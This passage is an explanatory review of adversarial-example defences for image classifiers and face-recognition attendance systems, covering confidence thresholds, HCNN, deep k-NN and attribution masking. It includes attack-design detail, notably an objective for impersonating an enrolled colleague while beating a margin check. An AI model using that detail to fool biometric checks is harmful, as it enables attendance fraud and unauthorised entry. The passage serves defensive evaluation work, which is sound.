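| 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% | 90.0% | 76.5% |

At the smallest radius, a threshold of 0.90 stopped four fifths of the successful attacks but also rejected 13.3% of the clean images. At a radius of 0.030, the same threshold stopped only about one in seven attacks. Raising the threshold to 0.99 stopped more than half of the attacks at that radius but rejected almost a quarter of the clean images.

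The threshold barely helped without adversarial training. On an ordinary network, the attack succeeded for 99.3% of images at a radius of 0.010 with no threshold, and for 98.9% with a threshold of 0.99. An attacker who can change the label an ordinary network gives an image can usually also make the network very confident in the new label.

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results near 0.03. The training attack may explore only a small part of such a large neighbourhood, leaving confident mistakes in the rest. Alternatively, the goal may be unrealistic, since changing every value by 0.03 can also turn an image into something close to random noise. They suggest training the network to be correct within a smaller radius, such as 0.01, and unsure beyond it.

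### Later tests of confidence

A larger study supports the claim that adversarial training makes confidence more informative. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary versions of the same designs. They measured calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. Under a standard gradient attack on CIFAR-10, the average calibration error was 0.27 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.68 for the ordinary ones.

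Confidence also helped identify the trained networks' mistakes, but only for attacks like those used in their training. Grabinski and colleagues found that for unfamiliar attacks, confidence was about as unreliable as in ordinary networks.

Three members of the HCNN team later tested rejection against stronger attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023). They set the rejection threshold so that an adversarially trained network rejected 5% of the clean images it classified correctly. They counted a failure if an attack produced a wrong answer that the network accepted, or if the network rejected or misclassified the clean image.

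They also tested CCAT (confidence-calibrated adversarial training), a method from 2020. It resembles the 2018 suggestion because it trains a network to spread its probability evenly over all labels when given an altered image. The third defence, their own CPR, doesn't use a confidence threshold. It searches for a nearby version of the image with a different label, and rejects the image if it finds one.

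| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Failures at radius 0.031 | Failures at radius 0.063 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 50.0% | 89.5% |
| CCAT | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| Adversarial training with CPR | 43.3% | 82.9% |

The threshold thus failed for half of the images at the radius used in training, and for nearly all at twice that radius. These figures include errors on clean images, which the 2018 test left out, so the two results are not directly comparable. Chen and colleagues attribute CCAT's poor results to their own attacks being stronger than those its designers had used.

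They also argue that most studies understate the harm of rejection, because counting every rejected attack as a success for the defence leaves out the effect on the person who gets no answer. When Chen and colleagues also counted rejections of images changed by less than half a brightness level as failures, CCAT failed on every image, while the result for the simple threshold hardly changed.

### Searching for a more confident version

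The second defence, HCNN, tries to recover the correct label instead of rejecting the image. Within a radius ξ of the incoming image x, it looks for the version z that achieves

max over z of { max over l of F(z)_l − λ · |z − x| }.

The first term rewards confidence in any label, and the second, weighted by λ, penalizes distance from the incoming image. The network then classifies z instead of x.

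Wu and colleagues solve this separately for each label:

1. For every label l, start from x and take gradient steps that raise F(z)_l minus the penalty, without leaving the search radius.
2. Compare the final values for all the labels.
3. Keep the version with the highest value, and let the network classify it.

The first step is almost the same as an attack that tries to make the network report label l. HCNN in effect runs this attack towards every label, including the correct one, and works only if the correct label reaches the highest confidence.

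Suppose an attacker has altered an image of a cat so that the network gives "dog" 0.55 and "cat" 0.40. The search towards "cat" reaches a confidence of 0.96 at a distance of 0.008, and the search towards "dog" reaches 0.88 at a distance of 0.002. Without a distance penalty, HCNN correctly chooses "cat". With λ = 20, the penalised values are 0.80 for "cat" and 0.84 for "dog", so the mistake remains because the heavy penalty favours results close to the attacker's image.

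The variant with λ = 0 is called Most Confident Neighbor. Another variant, Nearest Confident Neighbor, looks for the closest version whose confidence reaches a set level.

The search is slow. In the tests, it took 500 gradient steps for each of the ten labels, or 5,000 per image, whereas ordinary classification needs a single pass through the network. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing the separate searches with one search for low entropy, which means the network's probability is concentrated on few labels, but they report no results for this faster method.

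### How far the search can reach

The theory behind HCNN applies only if the search stays where confident mistakes are rare. Suppose an attacker moves an image by up to η, and the search moves it by up to ξ. The result can be as far as η + ξ from the original image, so the training radius has to satisfy

δ ≥ η + ξ.

The search must also be able to reach a version of the image that the network confidently labels correctly. The original image is often such a version, and the search can reach it if ξ is at least as large as η. If the defender relies on reaching the original, the two conditions together limit the defence to attacks of at most half the training radius, a limit of about 0.015 for the network in these tests.

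*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves a general result with the same factor of two. Suppose a network classifies clean images correctly, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within a distance ε. Then it can be used to build a classifier that correctly labels every altered version within ε/2. When the network rejects an image, the new classifier looks within ε/2 of it for a version that the network accepts, and uses the network's label for that version.

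HCNN's search closely resembles this construction. The proof assumes a perfect search, which is intractable for a neural network, so HCNN approximates it with gradient steps.

Tramèr's result also helps explain why correction may add little. At a radius of 0.020 and a threshold of 0.90, the 2018 network accepted a wrong answer for 14.7% of images and rejected 10.0% of the clean ones, so it failed on at most 24.7%, assuming the attacks found every mistake. The construction would then guarantee the correct label for at least 75.3% of images at a radius of 0.010. But in the 2018 test, the network already resisted the attack on 89% of images at that radius without any search. A search might do better than its guarantee, but an improvement over the network alone is not guaranteed.

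### What the search repaired

Wu and colleagues tested only the variant without a distance penalty. They took 1,000 images that the network classified correctly and attacked each one nine times, once towards each wrong label. Most of the 9,000 attacks lowered the network's confidence without changing its answer. Each test used the same radius for the attack and the search.

| Result | Both radii 0.010 | Both radii 0.015 |
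|---|---|---|
| Attacks that changed the label | 352 | 469 |
| Changed labels that the search repaired | 94 | 114 |
| Attacks that left the label correct | 8,648 | 8,531 |
| Correct labels that the search spoiled | 27 | 20 |
| Correct answers before the search | 96.1% | 94.8% |
| Correct answers after the search | 96.8% | 95.8% |

At the smaller radius, the search corrected about 27% of the changed labels. It also made 27 correct answers wrong, so the net gain was 67 correct answers out of 9,000.

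An attacker can choose the best of her nine attempts, so a more useful figure would be the number of images that withstood all nine, which Wu and colleagues do not report. In the rejection test, attacks at a radius of 0.010 succeeded on 11% of images. If this sample was similar, the 352 changed labels came from about 110 images, or roughly three per image. Correcting one label would not protect an image if another attack on it still worked.

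Wu and colleagues emphasise that when they ranked the ten versions from the search by confidence, the correct label was among the top two in 99.44% of cases at the smaller radius and 98.94% at the larger one. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an attack towards one wrong label may often leave the correct label in second place anyway, and the paper gives no comparable figure for the network without the search. A system that has to give one answer also still needs a way to choose between the two labels.

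### Gradient masking

Wu and colleagues warn that HCNN may cause gradient masking. Putting the image through hundreds of search steps first can make the gradient that an attacker would follow misleading or hard to compute. An attack may then fail even though many changes to the image would still fool the classifier, which makes the defence look stronger than it is.

To reduce this risk, the researchers designed their attacks to produce high-confidence mistakes, which was a fair test of the threshold. But when they tested the search, they attacked only the underlying network and ignored where the search would go next. A fully adaptive attack would alter a cat image so that the search moves towards "dog". Against such an attack, the search might repair fewer than 94 labels.

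Chen and colleagues used an attack of this kind against CPR, which also runs a search on each incoming image. The attack looks for an image that the network misclassifies with high confidence both before and after the search. CPR withstood a standard set of attacks on 60.7% of CIFAR-10 images and this adaptive attack on 57.4%. The drop of 3.3 percentage points is modest but larger than HCNN's gain in the 2018 test.

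### Similar defences under stronger attacks

Nobody appears to have published a new evaluation of HCNN's search. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, in which Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defences that change either the image or the network during classification. HCNN was not one of the nine, but it is the same kind of defence.

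All nine defences did worse than their designers had reported. Five of them used an already robust network, and none of those five improved on it. The defences also made classification between 2 and 518 times slower.

One of the nine, called Anti-Adversaries, raises the network's confidence much as HCNN does. Its designers reported that, with the defence, the network classified 79.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack. Croce and colleagues used an attack that needs only the network's final label, and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defence. The apparent gain came from making confidence scores useless to the attacker.

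HCNN can correct a network's mistake, as it did for the 94 images, because it searches towards every label. Anti-Adversaries raises confidence only in the label the network has already chosen, so it can hardly ever change the answer.

Another of the nine defences, which can also change the answer, pushes the image away from all the labels at once, on the theory that this changes a wrong label more easily than a correct one. Its designers had reported 65.7%, but Croce and colleagues measured 61.0%, compared with 63.0% for the network alone. A defence that can change answers therefore doesn't always help, and HCNN would need a similar test before anyone could rely on its small gain.

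Better training has since brought much larger gains. In 2018, Wu and colleagues noted that accuracy on CIFAR-10 could fall to 45.8% when a strong attacker targeted the kind of network they used. By 2024, adversarial training had raised accuracy under attack above 60%, and above 70% with additional training data, according to *On adversarial training and the 1 Nearest Neighbor classifier*. It also notes that this protection is mostly limited to the kinds of change used in training. The networks in this section were trained against small changes spread over the whole image, not printed patterns that change a few pixels a lot.

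## Would confidence thresholds or HCNN stop a patch in face recognition?

Nobody appears to have tested HCNN on faces or against any patch, so predictions about how it would perform in an attendance terminal depend on the method's assumptions, most of which don't hold for a worn pattern. A higher match threshold is a simpler confidence check that suits a face recogniser better, and some physical tests show how well it works.

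### Faint changes everywhere, or large changes in one place

HCNN's guarantee holds only if the combined changes from the attack and the search stay inside the training radius, which was about 0.03 in the 2018 tests. A patch can change a colour value by as much as 1, so it is outside that radius before the search begins.

Wu and colleagues' other condition, that the search can reach a version of the image that the model classifies confidently and correctly, is also hard to meet. When Ana wears patterned glasses, a search with a radius of 0.010 cannot reach her bare face, because it can shift each colour value by only 1% of its range.

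The search could still change the uncovered pixels to offset the pattern. Suppose the glasses cover 815 of the crop's 12,544 pixels (6.5%) and change each by 0.5 on average. In a unit that gives every pixel the same weight, the pattern can shift the sum by about 408 times that weight, while the search can shift it by at most 125 times that weight. Adversarial training should widen this gap, because it makes the network less sensitive to the faint changes that the search relies on.

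The adversarially trained network that HCNN needs may be a poor choice against patches. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports how often face classifiers named the right person when an attacker could freely change one region of the image.

| Share of the image changed | Ordinary network | Network trained against faint changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.30% | 94.15% |
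| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% |
| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% |
| 15% | 19.41% | 28.85% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% |

The adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one against patches of 5% and 10%, about the size of patterned glasses. Low confidence might still reveal some of its mistakes, but Grabinski and colleagues found that confidence is unreliable under attacks unlike those used in training.

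In principle, a developer could adapt HCNN to patches, though nobody appears to have tried. The proof that confident mistakes become rare works for any set of changes that the network learns to resist. The developer could train the network on patches and let the search repaint the covered region. Repainting would overwrite the attacker's pattern, but the software would first have to find the region, and it might paint Ben's features over Ana's eyes.

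The training half of a patch version of HCNN already exists in a method called DOA, which trains a network on faces with computed patterns inside rectangles. In the 2019 tests, it kept accuracy at 97.83% when the attacker could change 10% of the image. *FACESEC* later retrained five face classifiers with DOA and attacked them with other shapes. Patterned face masks still succeeded in more than 70% of attempts on four of the five. On FaceNet, retraining cut the masks' success from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers. The protection from a patch version of HCNN would probably also depend on the shapes used in training.

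### From ten labels to a gallery

HCNN also needs a probability for every label, which a closed-set classifier provides. *FACESEC* built such classifiers by adding a final layer with one output per person and training on 150 pictures of each of 100 people. An employer who did the same would have to collect far more pictures than usual and retrain the network whenever somebody joined.

A developer could instead turn the similarities to the gallery into probabilities. If x is the new embedding and g_1 to g_N are the stored ones, softmax gives person i the probability

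P_i = exp(s · S(x, g_i)) / Σ_j exp(s · S(x, g_j)),

where a larger s exaggerates the differences. With s = 30, the impersonation in which Ben scores 0.46, Ana 0.33 and Chen 0.20 gives Ben a probability of 98%. But a visitor with similarities of 0.25 to Ana, 0.10 to Ben and 0.05 to Chen would get a 98.7% probability of being Ana, although 0.25 is far below the match threshold. The probabilities sum to 1 across the people enrolled, so they leave no room for a stranger.

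The search could also use the similarities directly, looking for a nearby image whose embedding is closer to each enrolled person's record. This is the same search an impersonator would run, and it would raise strangers' scores too. The owner would then need a higher threshold to keep the same false match rate. HCNN would help only if the search raised the right person's score more than everyone else's, which nobody appears to have measured on faces.

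Even if it did, the search would be slow. Wu and colleagues used 500 gradient steps per label, so a gallery of 1,000 people would require 500,000 steps for each face. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per step, that would take 83 minutes. Searching only the five closest records would take 25 seconds, while a whole check-in takes 1.5 seconds on Idris and colleagues' phone app. A strong dodging pattern could also push the right person out of the top five.

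### Moving the match threshold

An open-set system's match threshold is already a confidence check. The next table extends the example of Ana, Ben and Chen with invented scores. The last column adds a second rule, which requires the best match to beat the runner-up by at least 0.15.

| Person at the camera | Ana's score | Ben's score | Chen's score | Threshold 0.40 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.40, margin 0.15 |
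|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, good light | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.18 | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Ana, poor light | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.17 | Ana | No match | Ana |
| Ana, weak dodging pattern | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.19 | Ana | No match | Ana |
| Ana, pattern aimed at Ben | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.20 | Ben | No match | No match |
| Outsider, pattern aimed at Ben | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.20 | Ben | No match | Ben |

Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 blocks both impersonations. It also rejects Ana in poor light, and a dodging pattern that was too weak at 0.40 now succeeds.

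Physical tests suggest that confidence thresholds give limited protection against impersonation. In Sharif and colleagues' six impersonations with printed glasses, a threshold on the classifier's probability reduced the attacks' average success rate from 68% to 54%. Pautov and colleagues' printed glasses and forehead sticker would have failed even at a threshold of 0.40. A higher threshold helps much less against a printed photograph of Ben, because ArcFace matched most faces on T-shirts even when its threshold was set for a false match rate of 0.1%.

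A confidence threshold could reject many genuine employees. At the rate Dai and colleagues measured for unfamiliar faces with a threshold of 0.53, around 190 people in an office of 1,000 would fail their first attempt each morning. Taking another picture may help someone who moved, but not someone whose face has changed since enrolment. Unlimited attempts would also help an impersonator.

Lowering the threshold makes dodging harder, but only for people wearing weak patterns. A threshold low enough to recognise the wearers of the *AdvHat* sticker, most of whom scored 0.2 or less, would accept many more strangers.

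### Why rejecting strangers makes dodging easier

*FACESEC*, presented at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2021, compares dodging in closed-set and open-set systems. It covers VGGFace, FaceNet and three depths of ArcFace. The closed-set test used one photograph of each of 100 people. The open-set test compared photographs of 100 people with other photographs of the same people, at a threshold set for a 0.1% false acceptance rate.

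The team added the patterns to image files. They used glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask with a grid of 16 by 8 colours, coarse enough to print on cloth. They also tried changing the whole image faintly, by up to 8 brightness levels. The table gives dodging rates for an attacker who knew neither the target's design nor its training data and computed the patterns on other networks.

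| Attack | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |
| Faint change to the whole image | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |

The team concludes that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. This holds for all three wearable patterns in the table, but the faint change worked better against closed-set systems.

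The decision rule explains at least part of the difference for worn patterns, because lowering Ana's own score can be enough to dodge an open-set system but not a closed-set one. But the two tests used different photographs and differently trained networks, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. The comparison also covers only dodging, so it isn't evidence against using a threshold to stop impersonation.

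The attacks succeeded much more often when the attacker knew the network's design. Against the closed-set FaceNet, stickers succeeded 92% of the time when the attacker knew only the design, and 1% when the attacker knew only the training data. When the attacker knew both, the wearable patterns succeeded in 94% to 100% of attempts across all five networks. The table may therefore understate the risk to a terminal built on a published network.

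### The margin over the second-best match

The margin is the difference between the two highest scores in a gallery search. When Ana impersonates Ben in the example, Ben's score is 0.46 and Ana's is 0.33, a margin of 0.13. In poor light, her genuine score of 0.48 is 0.28 above the next highest. A minimum margin of 0.15 would therefore reject the impersonation and accept the genuine match, even though their top scores are almost the same.

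It works here because the uncovered part of Ana's face still resembles her own record. The physical tests by Pautov and colleagues fit this pattern, since the target scored only 0.058 higher than the wearer's own record with the glasses and 0.068 higher with the forehead sticker.

However, the check depends on the impersonator being enrolled. The outsider in the last row has no record in the gallery, so the runner-up to Ben is Chen, and the margin of 0.26 looks normal. A one-to-one check against Ben's record has no runner-up unless the software also searches the rest of the gallery. Since a worker who covers for a colleague is usually enrolled too, a margin check is better at catching attendance fraud than break-ins.

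Requiring a minimum margin between the top two scores does little against dodging. In most of the video frames that Kaznacheev and colleagues show, unrelated people scored higher than the wearer of the forehead patch. If two strangers have similar scores, the margin may keep the system from recording the wrong name, but the wearer still goes unrecognised.

A required margin would reject some honest users every day. Identical twins, or colleagues whose faces the network scores as similar, may never have a large enough margin. The problem grows with the size of the gallery. No study cited here measures how many people a given margin would reject, so the system's owner would have to test it on the actual gallery.

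### Confidence from nearest neighbours

Another way to measure confidence is to check whether similar training images have the label the network predicted. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, do this at every layer of a network. They reason that an altered image may get the wrong label at the last layer while its representations in earlier layers still resemble those of the right class.

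For each layer, the software finds the 75 training images with the most similar output. It then counts the neighbours that disagree with a proposed label j:

α(x, j) = Σ over layers of (neighbours whose label is not j).

The software then compares this count with the counts for a separate calibration set of correctly labelled images. The label's support is the share of calibration images with at least as many disagreeing neighbours. The software chooses the label with the most support, and calls that support the answer's credibility. With four layers there are 300 neighbours. If 290 of them are sixes, 10 disagree with the label "six". If 300 of 750 calibration images have 10 or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 0.40.

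Credibility was good at flagging unfamiliar inputs, which resembles the task of rejecting a stranger. When Papernot and McDaniel gave pictures of letters to a network trained on handwritten digits, the average credibility was 6%, compared with an average softmax confidence of 33%.

The method also recovered many correct labels after attacks that ignored the neighbours. Accuracy on handwritten digits rose from 0.7% to 94.4% against an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake, but only from 0.7% to 16.8% against one that repeatedly pushes the image towards a mistake. Papernot and McDaniel then designed an adaptive attack that imitated the first-layer output of an image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of the handwritten digits and 70.0% of photographs of house numbers, though they argue that it often changed what a person would see.

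Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, soon developed a stronger attack that targeted the neighbours at all layers together. An image either is or is not among the 75 nearest, which gives an attacker no gradient to follow, so they replaced this hard cut-off with a smooth curve. With changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, accuracy on digits was 88.91% under their version of Papernot and McDaniel's attack and 17.44% under the new attack.

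Rejecting answers with a credibility below 0.1 caught most of the altered images, but 28% passed. With changes of up to 0.3, 43% passed. The threshold also reduced accuracy on unaltered digits from 98.83% to 91.15%, a large drop for such an easy task. The attack was not designed to maximise credibility, so one that was might pass more often.

*AdvKnn* (2019) describes another way to approximate the missing gradient. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved their own attack by updating the list of neighbours as the image changes. They tested three defences that combine nearest neighbours with a neural network, and none appeared more robust than an adversarially trained network.

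Researchers still use neighbours to find ordinary errors. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) filters out doubtful predictions on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, by their distance to training images in embedding space. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that when detectors of deliberate attacks rely on distances between features, they often get worse on deeper networks and complex data.

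An attendance system already searches for the nearest neighbour, but only among the final embeddings and with few pictures of each person. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors would need many more pictures. The early layers in the 2018 tests also produced tens of thousands of values per image, compared with 512 for a typical face embedding. Searching those layers may also match pictures by lighting instead of by person.

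### Attacks that aim for confidence

An attacker who wants to pass as Ben already maximises the score that the system compares with its match threshold. She can keep optimising after the pattern first works, until the score is well above the threshold. Many attacks on ordinary classifiers produce high confidence without this extra effort. In Papernot and McDaniel's tests on traffic signs, two standard attacks often made the network more than 90% confident in the wrong sign.

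To pass a margin check as well, she can lower the score of the runner-up while raising Ben's:

max over p of { S(f(A(x, p)), t) − μ · max over i ≠ t of S(f(A(x, p)), g_i) }.

Here t is Ben's record, the g_i are the other records in the gallery, and μ sets the weight of the second goal. She probably can't see the whole gallery, but her own record is likely to be the second-best match, and she can use a photograph of herself in its place.

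An attacker would have to anticipate hundreds of search steps in HCNN, which complicates the calculation but doesn't make an attack impossible. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes how attackers substitute an approximation for steps that have no usable gradient, such as JPEG compression. It concludes that detectors have to be tested against adaptive attacks, since many work only until the attacker knows about them. Neither HCNN nor a minimum margin appears to have been tested this way on faces.

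An attacker who wears a printed pattern has less control over the score than one who edits image files. With the glasses made by Pautov and colleagues, similarity to the target was 0.285 lower for the printed version than for the photographs used in the optimisation. Another pattern with the same loss would need a similarity of about 0.79 on the computer to reach 0.50 at the terminal. A higher threshold can therefore stop some worn patterns even when the attacker knows its value.

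Limiting access to the scores slows an attacker who has no similar network of her own. According to Kaznacheev and colleagues, the free tier of Microsoft's Azure Face service allows 20 transactions a minute, so their 10,000 comparisons would take more than eight hours.

### Choosing between the two errors

No setting of these checks reduces both attacks at once.

| Check | Attack it can reduce | Attack it can make easier | Main cost |
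|---|---|---|---|
| Higher match threshold | Impersonation | Dodging | Rejects honest users with poor pictures or changed faces |
| Lower match threshold | Dodging with weak patterns | Impersonation | Accepts more strangers, but rejects fewer honest users |
| Minimum margin | Impersonation by an enrolled person | Dodging | Rejects honest users who resemble someone else in the gallery |

A higher threshold combined with a minimum margin is reasonable at most attendance terminals, where impersonation is the main concern, but the same settings could make fraud easier at cameras that log departures.

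Staff also need a safe procedure for handling the extra rejections. If a guard lets people the terminal rejects sign in by hand without checking their identity cards, an impersonator can fail the face check and then write Ben's name.

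## How does attribution-based causal analysis detect a patch?

A patch has to change the network's decision from a small part of the image, so the pixels that contribute most to the false decision should lie mainly in that part. If software blacks out the few pixels that contributed most, a decision that depended on the patch should change, while a decision about an ordinary picture should stay the same because the rest of the picture also supports it. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) uses this idea to detect attacks.

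Unlike HCNN, this test can remove part of a printed pattern, because it changes a few pixels completely. However, it only raises an alarm, and someone still has to identify the person at the camera.

### Scoring the pixels

The test first gives every pixel an attribution, a score for how much that pixel contributed to the decision. The gradient is an unreliable score because it measures only the effect of a tiny change to the pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a single-input network, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

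Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, an image without content, to the actual image. The attribution of pixel i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα.

Here F is the network's score for the label it chose, x is the image and x' is the baseline, usually a black picture. The path is a straight line, so the image fades in from black to full brightness as α rises from 0 to 1. The integral is the pixel's average gradient along the path, and the factor in front is the change in the pixel's value from baseline to image. In the example, x goes from 0 to 2, and the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

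The pixels' attributions add up to F(x) − F(x'), a property called completeness. In practice, the computer replaces the integral with a sum of 20 to 300 steps, so scoring the pixels takes much less computation than HCNN's search. A developer can use completeness to check that the sum is accurate enough.

The scores depend partly on convention. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two inputs, and one input rises from 0 to 1 while the other rises from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while an older method from economics attributes half to each. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They argue that their method is the only one of its kind with certain desirable properties, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point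 to counterexamples and offer four other sets of conditions, each of which identifies the method uniquely.

The black baseline matters more for faces. A black pixel has x_i − x'_i = 0, so its attribution is zero even if it affects the decision. The black parts of a printed pattern would therefore never reach the top of the list, and blacking them out would change nothing. Dark skin would also tend to get lower attributions than light skin for the same average gradient. The owner of a system with a black baseline would need to check whether its false-alarm rate differed between people with lighter and darker skin.

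### Masking the highest scores

The software sorts the pixels by attribution and takes a share δ from the top. The causal neighbourhood is the set of all images it could make by masking any selection of those pixels:

N_δ(x) = { G(x, M) : M ⊆ the ⌈δk⌉ pixels with the highest attribution }.

Here k is the number of pixels, and G(x, M) is the image x with the pixels in M set to the baseline. An image is robust if the network gives the same label to every member of the set. The set is too large to check in full, since the top 0.4% of a 112-by-112 face crop is 51 pixels, which have more than two quadrillion subsets.

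Jha and colleagues therefore test only one image for each value of δ:

1. Compute the attributions and sort the pixels.
2. Keep only the pixels with positive attributions, which supported the decision.
3. Mask a small share of them, starting from the top, and classify the result.
4. If the label is the same, mask a slightly larger share and try again.
5. Stop when the label changes, and report the share masked at that point.

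A low result means that the decision hung on few pixels, which suggests an attack.

Masking all the top pixels at once, instead of testing every subset, relies on a theorem: if masking any subset of them changes the label, masking all of them does too. The theorem assumes monotonicity, meaning that masking more of the supporting pixels can only weaken the decision. Deep networks need not behave this way. A positive attribution is an average along the path from a black image to the input, and the effect of masking one pixel can depend on which others are visible.

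A made-up network with two pixels shows how the shortcut can fail. The pixels' brightness values, a and b, run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the similarity to Ben is 0.5 − 0.2(a + b) + 0.6ab. Both pixels are white in the picture.

| Pixels masked | Similarity to Ben | Result at a threshold of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | Ben |
| Either one | 0.30 | No match |
| Both | 0.50 | Ben |

Each pixel has an attribution of +0.10, so both count as support for Ben. Masking them together leaves the answer unchanged, so the test raises no alarm, although masking either one alone would have changed the answer. Masking in smaller steps would solve this case but not every case, because the algorithm masks pixels in a fixed order and never masks the second without the first.

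### Results on everyday photographs

The 2019 patch tests used Inception V3, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into categories. Two of the patches followed the method in *Adversarial Patch* (2017), which produces a sticker designed to dominate the network's output whatever else is in the picture. *Adversarial Patch* includes a demonstration in which a sticker placed on a table next to a banana made a network classify the scene as a toaster with 99% confidence. The third patch, a square of 50 by 50 pixels, was made with a similar method called LaVAN.

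Jha and colleagues added each patch to 1,000 images. The third column gives the share of successful attacks whose label changed when the software masked the top 0.4% of pixels.

| Label the patch aimed for | Successful attacks | Label changed after masking | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 347 | 99.71% | 1 |
| Toaster | 376 | 98.14% | 7 |
| Baseball | 747 | 99.20% | 6 |

The same masking also changed the label of 33% of clean images. Masking only 0.1% of the pixels still changed 18%.

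The banana and toaster patches were 25% in size, the smallest that fooled the network consistently, though they succeeded on only slightly more than a third of the images. In another test, with patch sizes from 25% to 40%, the smaller patches were easier to detect, probably because the important pixels were closer together. Masking 0.4% of the pixels in that test changed nearly 80% of the labels, noticeably fewer than in the table.

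Attacks that faintly change the whole image were harder to detect than the patches in the table. Masking 0.4% of the pixels changed the label of 71% to 76% of the images altered by FGSM and PGD, two attacks that shift every pixel along the gradient. For DeepFool and CW, which search for the smallest change that causes a mistake, the figures were 95% and 97%. On handwritten digits, masking the top 20% of pixels changed the label of 53% to 72% of attacked images and 19% of clean ones.

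A sticker next to a banana leaves the banana in view, so the network can still use it once the sticker's most important pixels are masked. Patterned glasses cover the eyes, and masking part of the pattern does not reveal them. The eyes are also likely to have high attributions on an ordinary face, so high scores there would not by themselves indicate a patch. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026), which presents a defence for robots, had a similar difficulty. The defence ranks parts of the camera image by attribution and masks them step by step, but both the patch and the robot's own arm scored highly. The software avoids masking the arm because it can calculate where the arm should be. A face recogniser has no comparable way to distinguish patterned glasses from the features it should use.

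Printing may make a patch easier to defend against. *Jujutsu* (2021), a later defence that also masks suspicious pixels, needed to mask less to recover the right label when the patch was printed than when it was digital. The paper suggests that a pattern is easier to disrupt once it has been printed and photographed. Its false alarms, too, became more frequent as it masked more.

### False alarms among 1,000 check-ins

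Suppose employees check in 1,000 times a day and 10 of those check-ins are attacks with a patch. If the test performs as it did on ImageNet, it detects about 10 attacks and raises false alarms for 33% of the other 990 check-ins, or about 327. Only about 3% of the alarms would be real, and a guard would probably stop investigating them after thirty false ones.

If π is the share of check-ins that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

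πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

The next table keeps 10 attacks in 1,000 check-ins and a detection rate of 99%, and varies only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 327 | 3% |
| 10% | 99 | 9% |
| 2% | 20 | 33% |
| 1% | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 91% |

*AtPatch* (2026) reports false-alarm rates from 2.0% to 9.9% for a newer detector, roughly the range between the second and third rows. The attacks are different, because this detector flags attention concentrated on too few parts of an image in networks that an attacker tampered with during training. Even the best rate, 2.0%, would produce two false alarms for every real one.

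One attack in 100 check-ins is also a high rate for an ordinary office. If one check-in in 1,000 were an attack, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real.

Taking more pictures would probably help little, because three pictures of one employee, taken seconds apart in the same light, are likely to produce the same result. If the errors were independent, about 36 of the 990 honest check-ins would fail the test three times in a row at a false-alarm rate of 33%, and so would 97% of the attacks.

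An owner could instead set the alarm level for the terminal by running the masking algorithm on a large number of honest check-ins and recording how many pixels it had to mask before each decision changed. The owner would then choose a level at which only 1%, or 0.1%, of honest check-ins triggered an alarm. Confirming a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 honest check-ins without a false alarm. The published results give little idea of how many attacks the test would still detect at that level. On ImageNet, masking 0.1% of the pixels, which would be 13 pixels of a face crop, already caused far too many false alarms.

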